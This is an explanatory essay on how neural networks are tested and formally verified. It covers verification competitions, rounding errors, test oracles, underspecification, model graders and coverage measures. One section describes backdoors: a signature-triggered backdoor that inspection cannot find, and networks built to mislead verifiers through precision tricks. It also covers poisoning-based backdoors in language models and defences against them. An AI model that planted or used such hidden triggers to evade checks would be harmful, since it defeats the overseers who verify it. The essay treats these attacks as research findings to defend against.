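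The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the arithmetic from there on is as continuous as it is for images. But only certain lists correspond to tokens. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the problem with an input that can only be "no" or "yes", which the network receives as 0 or 1. The network would also calculate an output for 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer. Almost all the points on a smooth path between two sentences are ones that no text can produce, so continuity along that path is little evidence of how the model behaves on real text.

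### Proving something about every input at once

Parnas's second remedy, mathematical logic, has suited neural networks better than his first, because a network has no parts that can be tested separately. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tried. It makes more use of frozen weights than any test does, because the proof is a calculation with their exact values, which anyone can repeat for the same weights.

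The simplest method runs ranges through the network in place of single numbers. For the toy network and every x from 0 to 1, it works like this:

1. The first hidden neuron computes max(0, x), so its output lies between 0 and 1.
2. The second computes max(0, 1 − x), which also lies between 0 and 1.
3. The network adds the two, so its output lies between 0 and 2.

This is a proof, and it required no tests. But it is rather weak, since the true output is always exactly 1. The method assumes both neurons can be at their highest at once, although one rises only when the other falls.

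Splitting the region gives tighter bounds. For x from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron gives 0 to 0.5 and the second 0.5 to 1, so the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half gives the same range. With 100 equal pieces, the bounds narrow to 0.99 and 1.01. Splitting works well with one input, but halving the range of each of 20 inputs already makes about a million pieces.

Better methods track how the output depends on x. For x from 0 to 1, neither neuron replaces its sum with zero, so the output is x + (1 − x), which is exactly 1.

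A neuron that is on for part of the region and off for the rest is harder to handle. For x from −1 to 1, the first neuron has a bend at 0. A verification program can enclose it between two straight lines, because max(0, x) is never below x and never above (x + 1)/2 in this region. Adding the second neuron, which equals 1 − x here, gives an output between 1 and 1.5 − x/2, and therefore between 1 and 2. This is the true range, whereas adding the two neurons' separate ranges would give 0 to 3.

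If the lines are too loose to settle the question, the program splits the problem according to which neurons are on. The customer in the earlier example needs an output of 1 for every input from 0 to 2. The first neuron is on throughout this range (at 0, counting it as on or off gives the same output), but the second switches off at 1. While both are on, the output is 1. When only the first is on, the output is x, which is wrong for every x above 1. The program can report 1.5 as a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property, and the customer can confirm it with a single run.

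Engineers were already using this approach for circuits in 1985. Parnas describes circuits that contain a few diodes, components that let current through in only one direction. Engineers list the diodes' possible on-off states and analyse the circuit's continuous behaviour in each. A neuron of the toy network's type behaves much like an ideal diode, but Parnas assumed the number of states was small.

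Two neurons have four on-off patterns, and 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many of these patterns can never occur. In the toy network, the two neurons can't both be off, because x would have to be below 0 and above 1. A verification program avoids most of the work by discarding such cases early, but no known method is fast for every network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a notoriously hard class, even for simple networks.

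### Aircraft collision avoidance, then and now

The best-known early proofs concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. It uses 45 small networks with 300 hidden neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and outputs either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One property the engineers wanted was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

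In 2017, researchers at Stanford University built a program called Reluplex to check such properties. Stanford Engineering's *Finally, a peek inside the ‘black box’ of machine learning systems* explains that Reluplex discarded impossible patterns as it went, so it had to examine only about a million cases instead of 2³⁰⁰. The researchers proved several properties, but some of the original checks took days and some never finished. Reluplex also couldn't handle networks with millions of neurons.

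The same checks are now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Each counterexample gives the developers an exact situation to examine.

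The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It encloses bent neurons between straight lines, as in the toy example, and splits the problem when the lines are too loose. The 94 per cent success rate doesn't show how often verification would work in industry, because the people who proposed the problems set the time limits and often removed cases that were too easy.

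Proofs are harder to get than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program, searches for a counterexample first and then tries one round of straight-line bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. A supplier who reports that a search found no failures has therefore done the easier part.

The verification programs also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, had 94 incorrect or incomplete results. Vibecheck came second with none, although its developers had an AI coding tool write it over two months. Wrong proofs are harder to catch than wrong counterexamples, which anyone can check by running the network. The competition accepts a reported proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 problems, ACT reported 200 proofs and the winner reported 123. No program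 found a valid counterexample, so ACT's proofs were accepted. The organisers want programs eventually to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check.

### How large a network, and how large a region

The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million weights, and the winner solved all 18 problems involving it. The 200 problems on which ACT and the winner differed involve two networks with only about 70,000 weights each. Both are *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, and their internal operations are harder to enclose. Their designers had cut them down to two or three layers to make verification possible. A large language model may have 80 layers and a million times as many weights.

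The size of the region matters just as much. For controllers with two to six inputs, the competition included properties that must hold for every state in the operating range. Three programs solved all 12 of these problems, proving that the property held in six and finding a counterexample in the other six. Such a proof supports the argument for thorough testing better than any number of test runs.

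For images, the proofs usually cover only inputs close to particular pictures. Cordeiro and colleagues give the standard definition: a network is *robust* around an input if every input within a small distance of it gives nearly the same output. A classifier is usually required to give all these inputs the same label.

Ladner and colleagues report that a network that sorts small colour pictures into ten classes labelled 83.5 per cent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66 per cent, the winning program could also prove that the label stays right if every colour value changes by up to two steps out of 255. The program ran out of time on 6.6 per cent, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The developers had trained this network to make proofs easier, which lowered its accuracy. Networks trained without this aim label well over 95 per cent of such pictures correctly.

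Each of these proofs covers about 10^2,147 pictures, because a picture has 3,072 colour values and each can take five levels within the permitted change. No tester could run even a tiny fraction of them. But there are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of this size, so all the proofs together cover less than one part in 10^5,000, and they do not cover a new photograph of a different cat.

The competition's results were worse for three networks that read traffic signs, the best of which gets over 96 per cent of German signs right. Its weights and internal signals are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, so its outputs can change abruptly. Across 45 problems on the three networks, the winning program found 36 counterexamples, and no program produced a proof for any of the problems.

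### Properties that nobody can write down

A proof needs an exact statement of the region and of what must hold there. ACAS Xu's region could be stated exactly because "straight ahead and approaching" translates directly into ranges of angles and speeds. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The properties to check include ranges that the estimate must stay in and directions in which it must move when the readings change. Seven programs solved all 62 of these problems.

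Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will meet in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. For example, nobody can write down a range of pixel values that means "a photograph containing a cyclist". Proving robustness around a labelled picture avoids this difficulty, because a person has already said what the picture shows, but the proof covers only near-copies of that picture.

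Some researchers use a second network to specify the input images. In one competition benchmark, one network generates images of a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates that distance. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. It can then prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for whole ranges of scenes. The winner solved 20 of the 21 problems. The proofs cover only images that the image-generating network can produce, which may differ from what a real camera records.

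The safeNLP benchmark does something similar for text. It uses sentences that a chatbot should recognise, such as a user asking whether it is a robot. Researchers made many variants of each sentence by adding typing errors, replacing words or rephrasing it. They turned them all into embeddings of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around these points. A verifier has to prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box.

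The winner proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that might not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the box, and it does not cover the much larger language model that computes the embeddings.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers prove properties of the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network runs on a chip that rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. A more precise proof doesn't help, because the deployed network would still round.

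The order of addition is enough to cause this. Take the earlier example of a chip that keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 and seven 4s. The exact sum is 1,028. Suppose that a careful verifier allows for rounding by always rounding its lower limit down and its upper limit up, and that it splits the sum between two cores:

1. The first core adds three 4s to 1,000, which gives a range of 1,000 to 1,030.
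2. The second core adds the other four 4s and gets exactly 16.
3. Together they give 1,016 to 1,046, which the verifier widens to 1,010 to 1,050.

The verifier proves that the sum is at least 1,010, which is true in exact arithmetic. But a single core that adds the numbers one by one gets 1,000.

With ordinary networks, such differences matter mainly when two scores are almost equal, but an attacker can make them matter much more. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because it can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. A network could contain this sum as a hidden switch, behaving well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A verifier that gets 1 would approve the network, even though it would behave badly on customers' computers that get 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that change their behaviour in this way depending on the precision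 or the order of addition, and these networks misled every verifier tested.

The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding, so in 2026 they began checking each counterexample with one fixed version of the software and no allowance for error in the input. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the verdicts repeatable, but acknowledge that no rule can settle cases right at the boundary for every possible computer.

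Developers can close much of this gap by basing proofs on the arithmetic the product actually uses. If the order of addition is fixed and known, as it is in a small controller or with batch-invariant code, a verifier can follow the same order. Szász and colleagues also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error in advance. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space.

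### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism in a network that lets whoever planted it change the network's output by slightly altering the input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a buyer who has all the weights cannot always find a backdoor by examining them, however closely.

They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to change the last few digits of any application so that the network approves the loan, and it can sell this service to applicants.

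One version of the backdoor works with any model and uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a step that checks the least important digits of the input for a valid signature. If there is one, the backdoored model gives the company's chosen answer. Otherwise, it runs the original model. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, testers who can only run the backdoored model have no practical chance of finding an input on which it differs from the original.

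Someone who can look inside the model might detect that version of the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result, in which an inspector who has the weights and the training data still can't tell a backdoored network from a clean one. The result covers only certain simple types of network, including those with a single hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random. The company uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The result also assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, some of which are used in cryptography.

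This limits formal verification as well. If a fast verifier could prove clean networks of this type robust and never wrongly approved a backdoored one, people could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. A fast verifier that never wrongly approves a backdoored network must therefore fail to approve the clean ones too. But the theorem doesn't invalidate a completed proof for a particular network, and it doesn't cover networks trained to make proofs easy.

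Nobody has extended the stronger result to every kind of network or every way of planting a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. The training procedure must then learn the secret rule from those examples, so a defender who has the weights and just as many labelled examples, including inputs that trigger the backdoor, can run the same procedure to learn the rule. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this. The defender still has to obtain the triggering inputs, and the result doesn't apply to a supplier who controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly.

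Buyers can also protect themselves without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier trained the network correctly. The buyer can also add random noise to each input, which can destroy a carefully chosen change to its last digits. The buyer has to know roughly how large such changes could be, because an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. Training the network a little further is less reliable, because the signature version of the backdoor can survive it.

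## Knowing whether an output is right

A proof can cover every input in a region, but someone first has to write down the property to be proved. Similarly, testing needs a way to decide whether each output is right.

A *specification* defines which outputs are acceptable for each permitted input. Mathematically, it is a set of pairs (x, y), where y is an acceptable output for input x. A specification may accept exactly one output per input or many. A *test oracle* is anything used to decide whether a system's output for a given input passes or fails. It may be a formula, a second program, a stored label or a person.

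Without an oracle, even a repeatable test can't show whether an output is right. The toy network returns 1.5 for an input of 1.5 every time a tester runs it. Those same results would all be failures for a customer who needs an output of 1 everywhere from 0 to 2, and all passes for a customer who wants positive numbers returned unchanged.

### Programs that nobody can check

Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the classic statement of the problem in 1982 in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if an oracle exists in theory but is too hard to use in practice.

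Some of these programs were written to calculate an answer that nobody knows. Others produce more output than anyone can check. In a third group, the tester is confident about what the program should do but has misunderstood it, so the tests compare the program with the wrong specification. Weyuker was writing about conventional software, but her groups fit neural networks well. A network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last belongs to the first group, because nobody knows the answer until the part fails.

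Weyuker wrote that testers can still try simple inputs whose answers they know, or write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs. She called the second program a *pseudo-oracle* because it can be wrong too.

### A square root, a pedestrian and a piece of advice

A square-root routine has an excellent oracle because a tester can check its output by multiplication, without knowing the correct root. For an input x of 0 or more, the output y must be at least 0, and y² must be within, say, 0.0001 of x. For an input of 2, an output of 1.41421 passes because its square is about 1.99999, but 1.4141 fails because its square is about 1.9997.

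For a pedestrian detector, the oracle is usually a set of labels. People draw a box around each pedestrian in a collection of photographs, and a program checks whether the network's boxes overlap theirs enough. Many developers have used KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed in Germany. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had people recheck KITTI's pedestrian labels and found that at least 18 per cent were missing or badly placed (*From Label Error Detection to Correction*, 2025).

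The question "Is it a pedestrian?" left room for disagreement, so the researchers split it into two: whether the object is a real human, and what the person is doing. At least 11 people answered each question. If 10 of 11 say the object is human and 8 of 11 say the person is standing or walking, the label is a 66 per cent probability of a pedestrian (10/11 × 8/11).

A year later the group relabelled all seven kinds of object in KITTI, along with three other collections. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, report that the number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the additions were small or partly hidden, or lay in areas that the original labellers had marked "don't care". By a generous count, 22,710 objects had no original label. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new labellers largely agreed,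 only 961 had none. The two counts differ so much because they use different criteria for which objects a detector has to find, and those criteria belong in the specification.

The ranking of detectors stayed much the same with the new labels. Imperfect labels can therefore show which of two detectors is better, but a detector's absolute score depends heavily on who drew the boxes and what instructions they had.

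People disagree even more about what a pedestrian is going to do, which a driver has to judge before deciding whether to brake. For the *PSI* (2021) collection, 74 people watched videos of traffic and judged pedestrians' intentions. In more than 30 per cent of cases, disagreement peaked above 50 per cent.

An assistant's advice is even harder to check. If someone asks whether to leave a job to care for a sick parent, two sensible friends might give opposite answers that are both good. A tester can fail a reply that invents a state benefit or insults the parent, but a vast number of other replies remain, and people have no agreed way to choose among them.

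### Why examples and a loss function are not a specification

Developers do have two things that resemble a specification, the labelled examples and the *loss function*. The loss function is a formula that measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels as a single number. Training adjusts the network to reduce that number.

Training examples express a requirement such as "detect every car" only implicitly, as Iain Whiteside explains in *The Twists and Turns of Validating Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, an episode of the podcast Building Better Systems. Whiteside worked on validating self-driving cars at the British company Five. At one time of year, the low sun caused lens flares on the company's cameras, at about the height of traffic lights and looking rather like them. A person who understood the requirement would know at once that a flare isn't a traffic light,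 but the training examples had not made this clear.

A typical loss function also doesn't distinguish the errors that matter from those that don't. Misjudging the size of a car 100 metres away is usually harmless at 30 miles an hour, but the same error at 20 metres may not be. Whiteside's team therefore wrote explicit rules, which he calls partial specifications. For example, one rule allows the error to be 10 per cent larger for distant vehicles, and another requires that the system not lose track of a vehicle it has already detected.

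The examples and the loss function define a target for average performance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares a good score on test data to a contract about the network's average performance on future inputs of the same kind. The contract doesn't cover any particular input, or inputs of a different kind.

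Many different networks can score about equally well on the same test data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many such networks. Their first example is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2. If β is 0.4 and D is 5, the rate is also 0.2, so early case counts can't distinguish the two models. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the same time in the first model, compared with about 15 per cent in the second.

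### Networks with equal scores

To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on a large photo collection, ImageNet, 50 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. The researchers also produced 30 versions of a larger classifier, BiT, by repeating its last stage of training with different random starts. Then they ran *stress tests*, which check behaviour that ordinary test data doesn't cover. In some, they distorted the test photographs severely. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets:

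| Test photographs | ResNet-50, 50 versions | BiT, 30 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

On ordinary photographs, the ResNet-50 versions were almost equally accurate. On pixelated ones, their scores varied more than 20 times as much, and a version's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. Despite their similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, two versions gave different labels to 16 per cent of them on average. They differed on 51 per cent of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

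A medical example is more worrying than the pixelated images, because nobody would use a classifier where it gets only a fifth of the answers right. The researchers trained ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease, and tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The versions' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test. This matters in practice because a clinic may well buy a new type of camera.

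Later studies have found the effect elsewhere. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images. For each task and design, they compared 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. Statistical tests almost never showed that one was more accurate than another. Yet the share of cases whose diagnosis depended on the choice of network ranged from 1.2 per cent for one design on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasound. The second figure needs some caution. The ultrasound collection was so small that even a real difference in quality would be hard to establish, and accuracy on it could vary by as much as 16 per cent between networks of one design.

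A speech-recognition experiment gives a cleaner result. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted one model to transcribe audiobooks six times, changing only the random seed. On new audiobook recordings, the six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version that did best on the audiobooks did worst. More training data and more varied data reduced but did not eliminate the seed's effect on how unequally the system treated different groups of speakers.

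Larger networks may also be more consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found 50 training runs of small language models mostly consistent, with a few outliers. Lockfisch and colleagues saw fewer conflicting diagnoses wherever a larger network was also more accurate. But safety training may be more fragile. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuned versions of the same model that differed only in seed received different harmfulness scores.

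Underspecification is a property of the training procedure, so it doesn't make a frozen network vary. Testers can run the stress tests on their particular network. But they can't infer from a good score on ordinary tests that they have one of the better versions, and they have to think of the right stress test.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, raises a related worry in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). He asks whether acceptable answers in tests are enough to justify using an AI system in war if nobody knows how it reaches them, since it may be right for the wrong reasons and the same logic may later produce a disastrous answer.

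This has happened in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Such a network can score well on clinic photographs and fail on one a patient takes at home.

The reasons for a network's output matter only for inputs that nobody has tested. We can therefore rely on good test results only as far as the inputs in use resemble those in the tests, and on a battlefield there is little assurance that they will. Testers can find out whether the ink in a photograph influenced a diagnosis by erasing it and running the network again, but they would have to suspect the ink first.

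Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and to demand more of it where a mistake would do more harm. He acknowledges that people make mistakes too, but argues that we can identify and understand their errors and learn from them, which may be impossible or too slow with AI. However, testers can replay a network's mistake with one detail changed, which they can't do with a soldier's.

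### Checking one output against another

Even when nobody knows the right output, testers may know how two outputs should be related. A *metamorphic test* checks that relation.

Suppose a customer needs the same output for every input from 0 to 2, but the tester doesn't know what that output should be. The tester runs the toy network on 0.5 and gets 1, then runs it on 1.5 and gets 1.5. The outputs differ, so at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the right answer. But a network that returned 7 for every input would pass every test of this kind, even if 7 were wrong, because metamorphic tests detect only inconsistencies between outputs.

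Whiteside describes a version of this test for cars. His team randomly turned up to about 10 per cent of an image's pixels black or white and checked whether the network still drew roughly the same box around each vehicle or person. It usually did, but a little noise could make the box disappear or change shape dramatically when a dark van was against a dark background or a pedestrian was leaning against a pole. The test needs no labels, so a team can run it on everything its cars record and have a person review the images where the boxes change much.

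The relation is a partial specification, and it can be wrong. Mirroring a photograph shouldn't affect whether it contains a pedestrian, but it should change the label of a "left turn only" sign to "right turn only". Adding enough noise makes the pedestrian invisible, and a network that still reported one would have no evidence for it in the image.

### Comparing several models

Weyuker's pseudo-oracle also works with networks. If two classifiers give the same picture different labels, and only one label can be right, at least one classifier has made a mistake. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several networks on each patient's images and referring the case to a doctor when too few agree. This catches diagnoses that depend on the seed, but not errors that all the networks share, which the researchers also found.

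The second system can also have an advantage over the first. Whiteside's team checked the network in the car against larger networks that processed the recordings after the drive. These larger networks could use later frames as well as earlier ones, and a van half hidden in one frame might be in plain view a second later.

If a language model writes several programs for the same task and they all behave alike, that is weak evidence that the task description was complete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and had each model write ten programs per task. On 50 to 73 per cent of the incomplete tasks in one collection, depending on the model and the version of the tasks, it found no difference in what the ten programs did.

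### People and models as graders

Developers often ask people to grade open-ended answers. Cem Kaner argues in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that any oracle, or means of judging whether an output is right, is useful but fallible. It can miss a fault or flag a good output as faulty.

Expert graders make both kinds of error, or at least disagree about which kind has been made. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys scored answers to legal research questions against a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer must get right. Although each of the 341 items called for a narrow judgement, the attorneys' individual verdicts matched the majority of the three only 83.4 per cent of the time, so a developer who hired just one of them would get a different verdict from the majority on about one item in six.

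Human grading is also slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model grade the answers. In the same study, GPT-5.4 had 5.6 per cent false positives and 7.0 per cent false negatives when compared with the attorneys' majority. An answer passed only if it satisfied every item, so small errors could have added up, but GPT-5.4 still agreed with the majority on 86.7 per cent of whole answers, close to the attorneys' own 87.9 per cent.

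How accurately a model grades answers varies widely with the model and the type of question. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders in *Reliability without Validity*. On questions with an objectively correct answer, the graders were right 65 to 96 per cent of the time. When they had to predict which of two answers people preferred, they all scored between 79 and 85 per cent, excluding ties. This narrower range probably has more to do with the people than the models, because people's tastes differ and no grader can match them all.

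Two of the 21 graders were almost perfectly repeatable but strongly biased. One, Qwen 3 8B, was given every pair of answers in both orders and favoured the same position about 69 per cent of the time. An unbiased grader would have chosen each position equally often. Swapping the answers, a metamorphic test of the grader, revealed a bias that repeated runs could not have exposed.

Even an accurate grader can give mostly false warnings if real faults are rare. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of medical AI agents at work and had models look for them. If 1 per cent of cases were unsafe, only 25 per cent of the strongest grader's warnings would be real. Suppose a grader catches 84 per cent of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 2.5 per cent of safe ones. Among 10,000 cases, 100 of them unsafe, it would give 84 real warnings and about 248 false ones.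 If 5 per cent of cases were unsafe, the study estimates that 63 per cent of warnings would be real. The strongest graders it tested were fairly small open models from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but any grader that wrongly flags some safe cases will give a larger share of false warnings as faults become rarer.

Adding graders helps less than one might expect, because their errors often coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If two graders each err on 8 per cent of cases, independent errors would coincide in 0.64 per cent of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, they coincide in about 5 per cent, so when one grader is wrong, the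 other usually is too.

On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the three models averaged only 71 per cent accuracy, and their majority vote reached 68 per cent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern on medical questions, where three language models repeated 55.8 per cent of another grader's errors, compared with an expected 27.5 per cent. Developers therefore still need some cases that people have judged carefully, to find out what their automatic graders miss.

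### Published rules of behaviour

A grader needs a standard, and some developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. These documents are partial specifications, because they rule out some outputs and leave many others open.

A rule that a model must never help anyone build a biological weapon is fairly easy to test, because testers can write requests for such help in many wordings and check that the model refuses. A rule against flattery is harder to test, because somebody has to judge where politeness becomes flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec already contained a rule against flattery when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the release tests included no way to judge whether a response broke it.

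Rules can also conflict, for example when an honest answer would be unkind. The documents rank some of their principles and leave the rest to the model's judgement. Anthropic's constitution deliberately combines a short list of absolute prohibitions with a general preference for good judgement over strict rules. That may well produce better advice, but it gives a tester less to check. Because the documents are public, outsiders can still look up whether the developer intended a behaviour, such as a model declining to give its opinion on abortion.

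### Ordinary software has gaps too

A defender of the argument for thorough testing can reply that conventional software rarely has a complete specification either. Weyuker's untestable programs were conventional, and so is most of the software that Kaner's students test. Exact documentation helps where it exists. Peters's (1995) thesis, *Generating a Test Oracle From Program Documentation*, supervised by David Parnas, shows how to derive an oracle from it. But few teams write documentation this precise, and nobody has written down what a word processor should do in every situation.

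Neural networks and conventional code differ in degree in how easily testers can tell whether an output is right, and conventional code isn't always easier to check. Testers can compare Collins Aerospace's neural network altitude adviser with the algorithm it replaced, but they have no such reference for a climate simulation that people wrote line by line. The difference is often large, though, because developers tend to choose neural networks for tasks that nobody can specify well enough to program.

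When a program's specification omits a case, a programmer still has to write something, and a reviewer can find that line and object to it. Even when programmers filled a gap by accident, as Ariane 5's engineers did by reusing old code, a reader of the code could have found the mistake. In a neural network, the random seed may determine what happens in the omitted case, as it did when the eye-disease networks were given images from an unfamiliar camera. That behavior usually stays hidden until somebody tries an input that reveals it and can tell that the output is wrong.

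## Measuring how much of a network has been tested

A fault can stay hidden until somebody tries the right input, so testers need a way to judge whether they have tried enough inputs. Programmers often use *coverage*, the share of a program's lines, or of some other countable set of items, that the tests have exercised. If a fifth of the lines never run during testing, the tests provide no evidence about that fifth. Since 2017, researchers have looked for a similar measure for neural networks.

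### Lines, branches and conditions

This five-line program decides whether a cockpit alarm sounds. It should sound only if the aircraft is both low and sinking fast:

```
def alarm(low, sinking):
    sound = False
    if low and sinking:
        sound = True
    return sound
```

*Statement coverage* is the share of lines that the tests have run. A single test with both inputs true runs all five. *Branch coverage* requires each "if" to come out both ways, so the tester has to add a second test, perhaps with both inputs false. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, requires tests showing that each input can change the decision on its own, which takes the first three tests in this table:

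| Low | Sinking | Correct program | Program with "or" by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | sounds | sounds |
| true | false | silent | sounds |
| false | true | silent | sounds |
| false | false | silent | silent |

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and". The top and bottom rows together give full statement and branch coverage, but they miss the mistake because both versions give the same result in those rows. Two of the MC/DC tests reveal it. MC/DC also remains practical as programs grow, since ten conditions joined by "and" need only 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. The aviation standard DO-178C requires MC/DC at level A, its most demanding safety level.

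A program can have full coverage and still be wrong. If the alarm should also stay silent on the ground and the programmer forgot this, coverage won't reveal the omission, because there is no line of code to report as untested. If another part of the software treats "low" as below 500 feet when the requirement says 600, tests at 200 and 2,000 feet will still pass. A line also counts as covered even if nobody checked the result. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research suggesting that even ordinary code coverage may not correlate with finding more defects. So although low coverage is a reliable warning, high coverage is much weaker evidence of quality.

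### One input runs every line

The program that evaluates a network is short, and it is much the same for every network. The lecture slides *testing DNN* write out its core roughly like this:

```
for each neuron:
    total = added constant
    for each incoming number:
        total = total + weight * number
    output = 0
    if total > 0:
        output = total
```

When the toy network f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x) receives an input of 3, the first neuron's total is 3, so its output becomes 3. The second neuron's total is −2, so its output stays 0. This one input runs every line and takes the "if" both ways. It also satisfies MC/DC, because the "if" has only one condition. A network with a billion weights uses the same few lines, and almost any input would cover them all.

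Line coverage helps test ordinary programs because different behaviours usually come from different lines of code. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, and the same lines process all of them. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured line coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of each network's code.

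### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is *active* for an input if its output is above a chosen threshold t. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n in N with output(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) ÷ (number of neurons in N)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage. It is at least harder to satisfy than line coverage. With an activation threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code activated no more than 34 per cent of the neurons in any of the 15 networks, and at most 1.5 per cent in the three large image classifiers.

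Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss errors, as the toy network shows. With a threshold of 0, an input of 0.5 activates both hidden neurons, so one test gives 100 per cent coverage. If a customer needs an output of 1 for every input, that test passes because f(0.5) = 1, but it misses the wrong output f(2) = 2.

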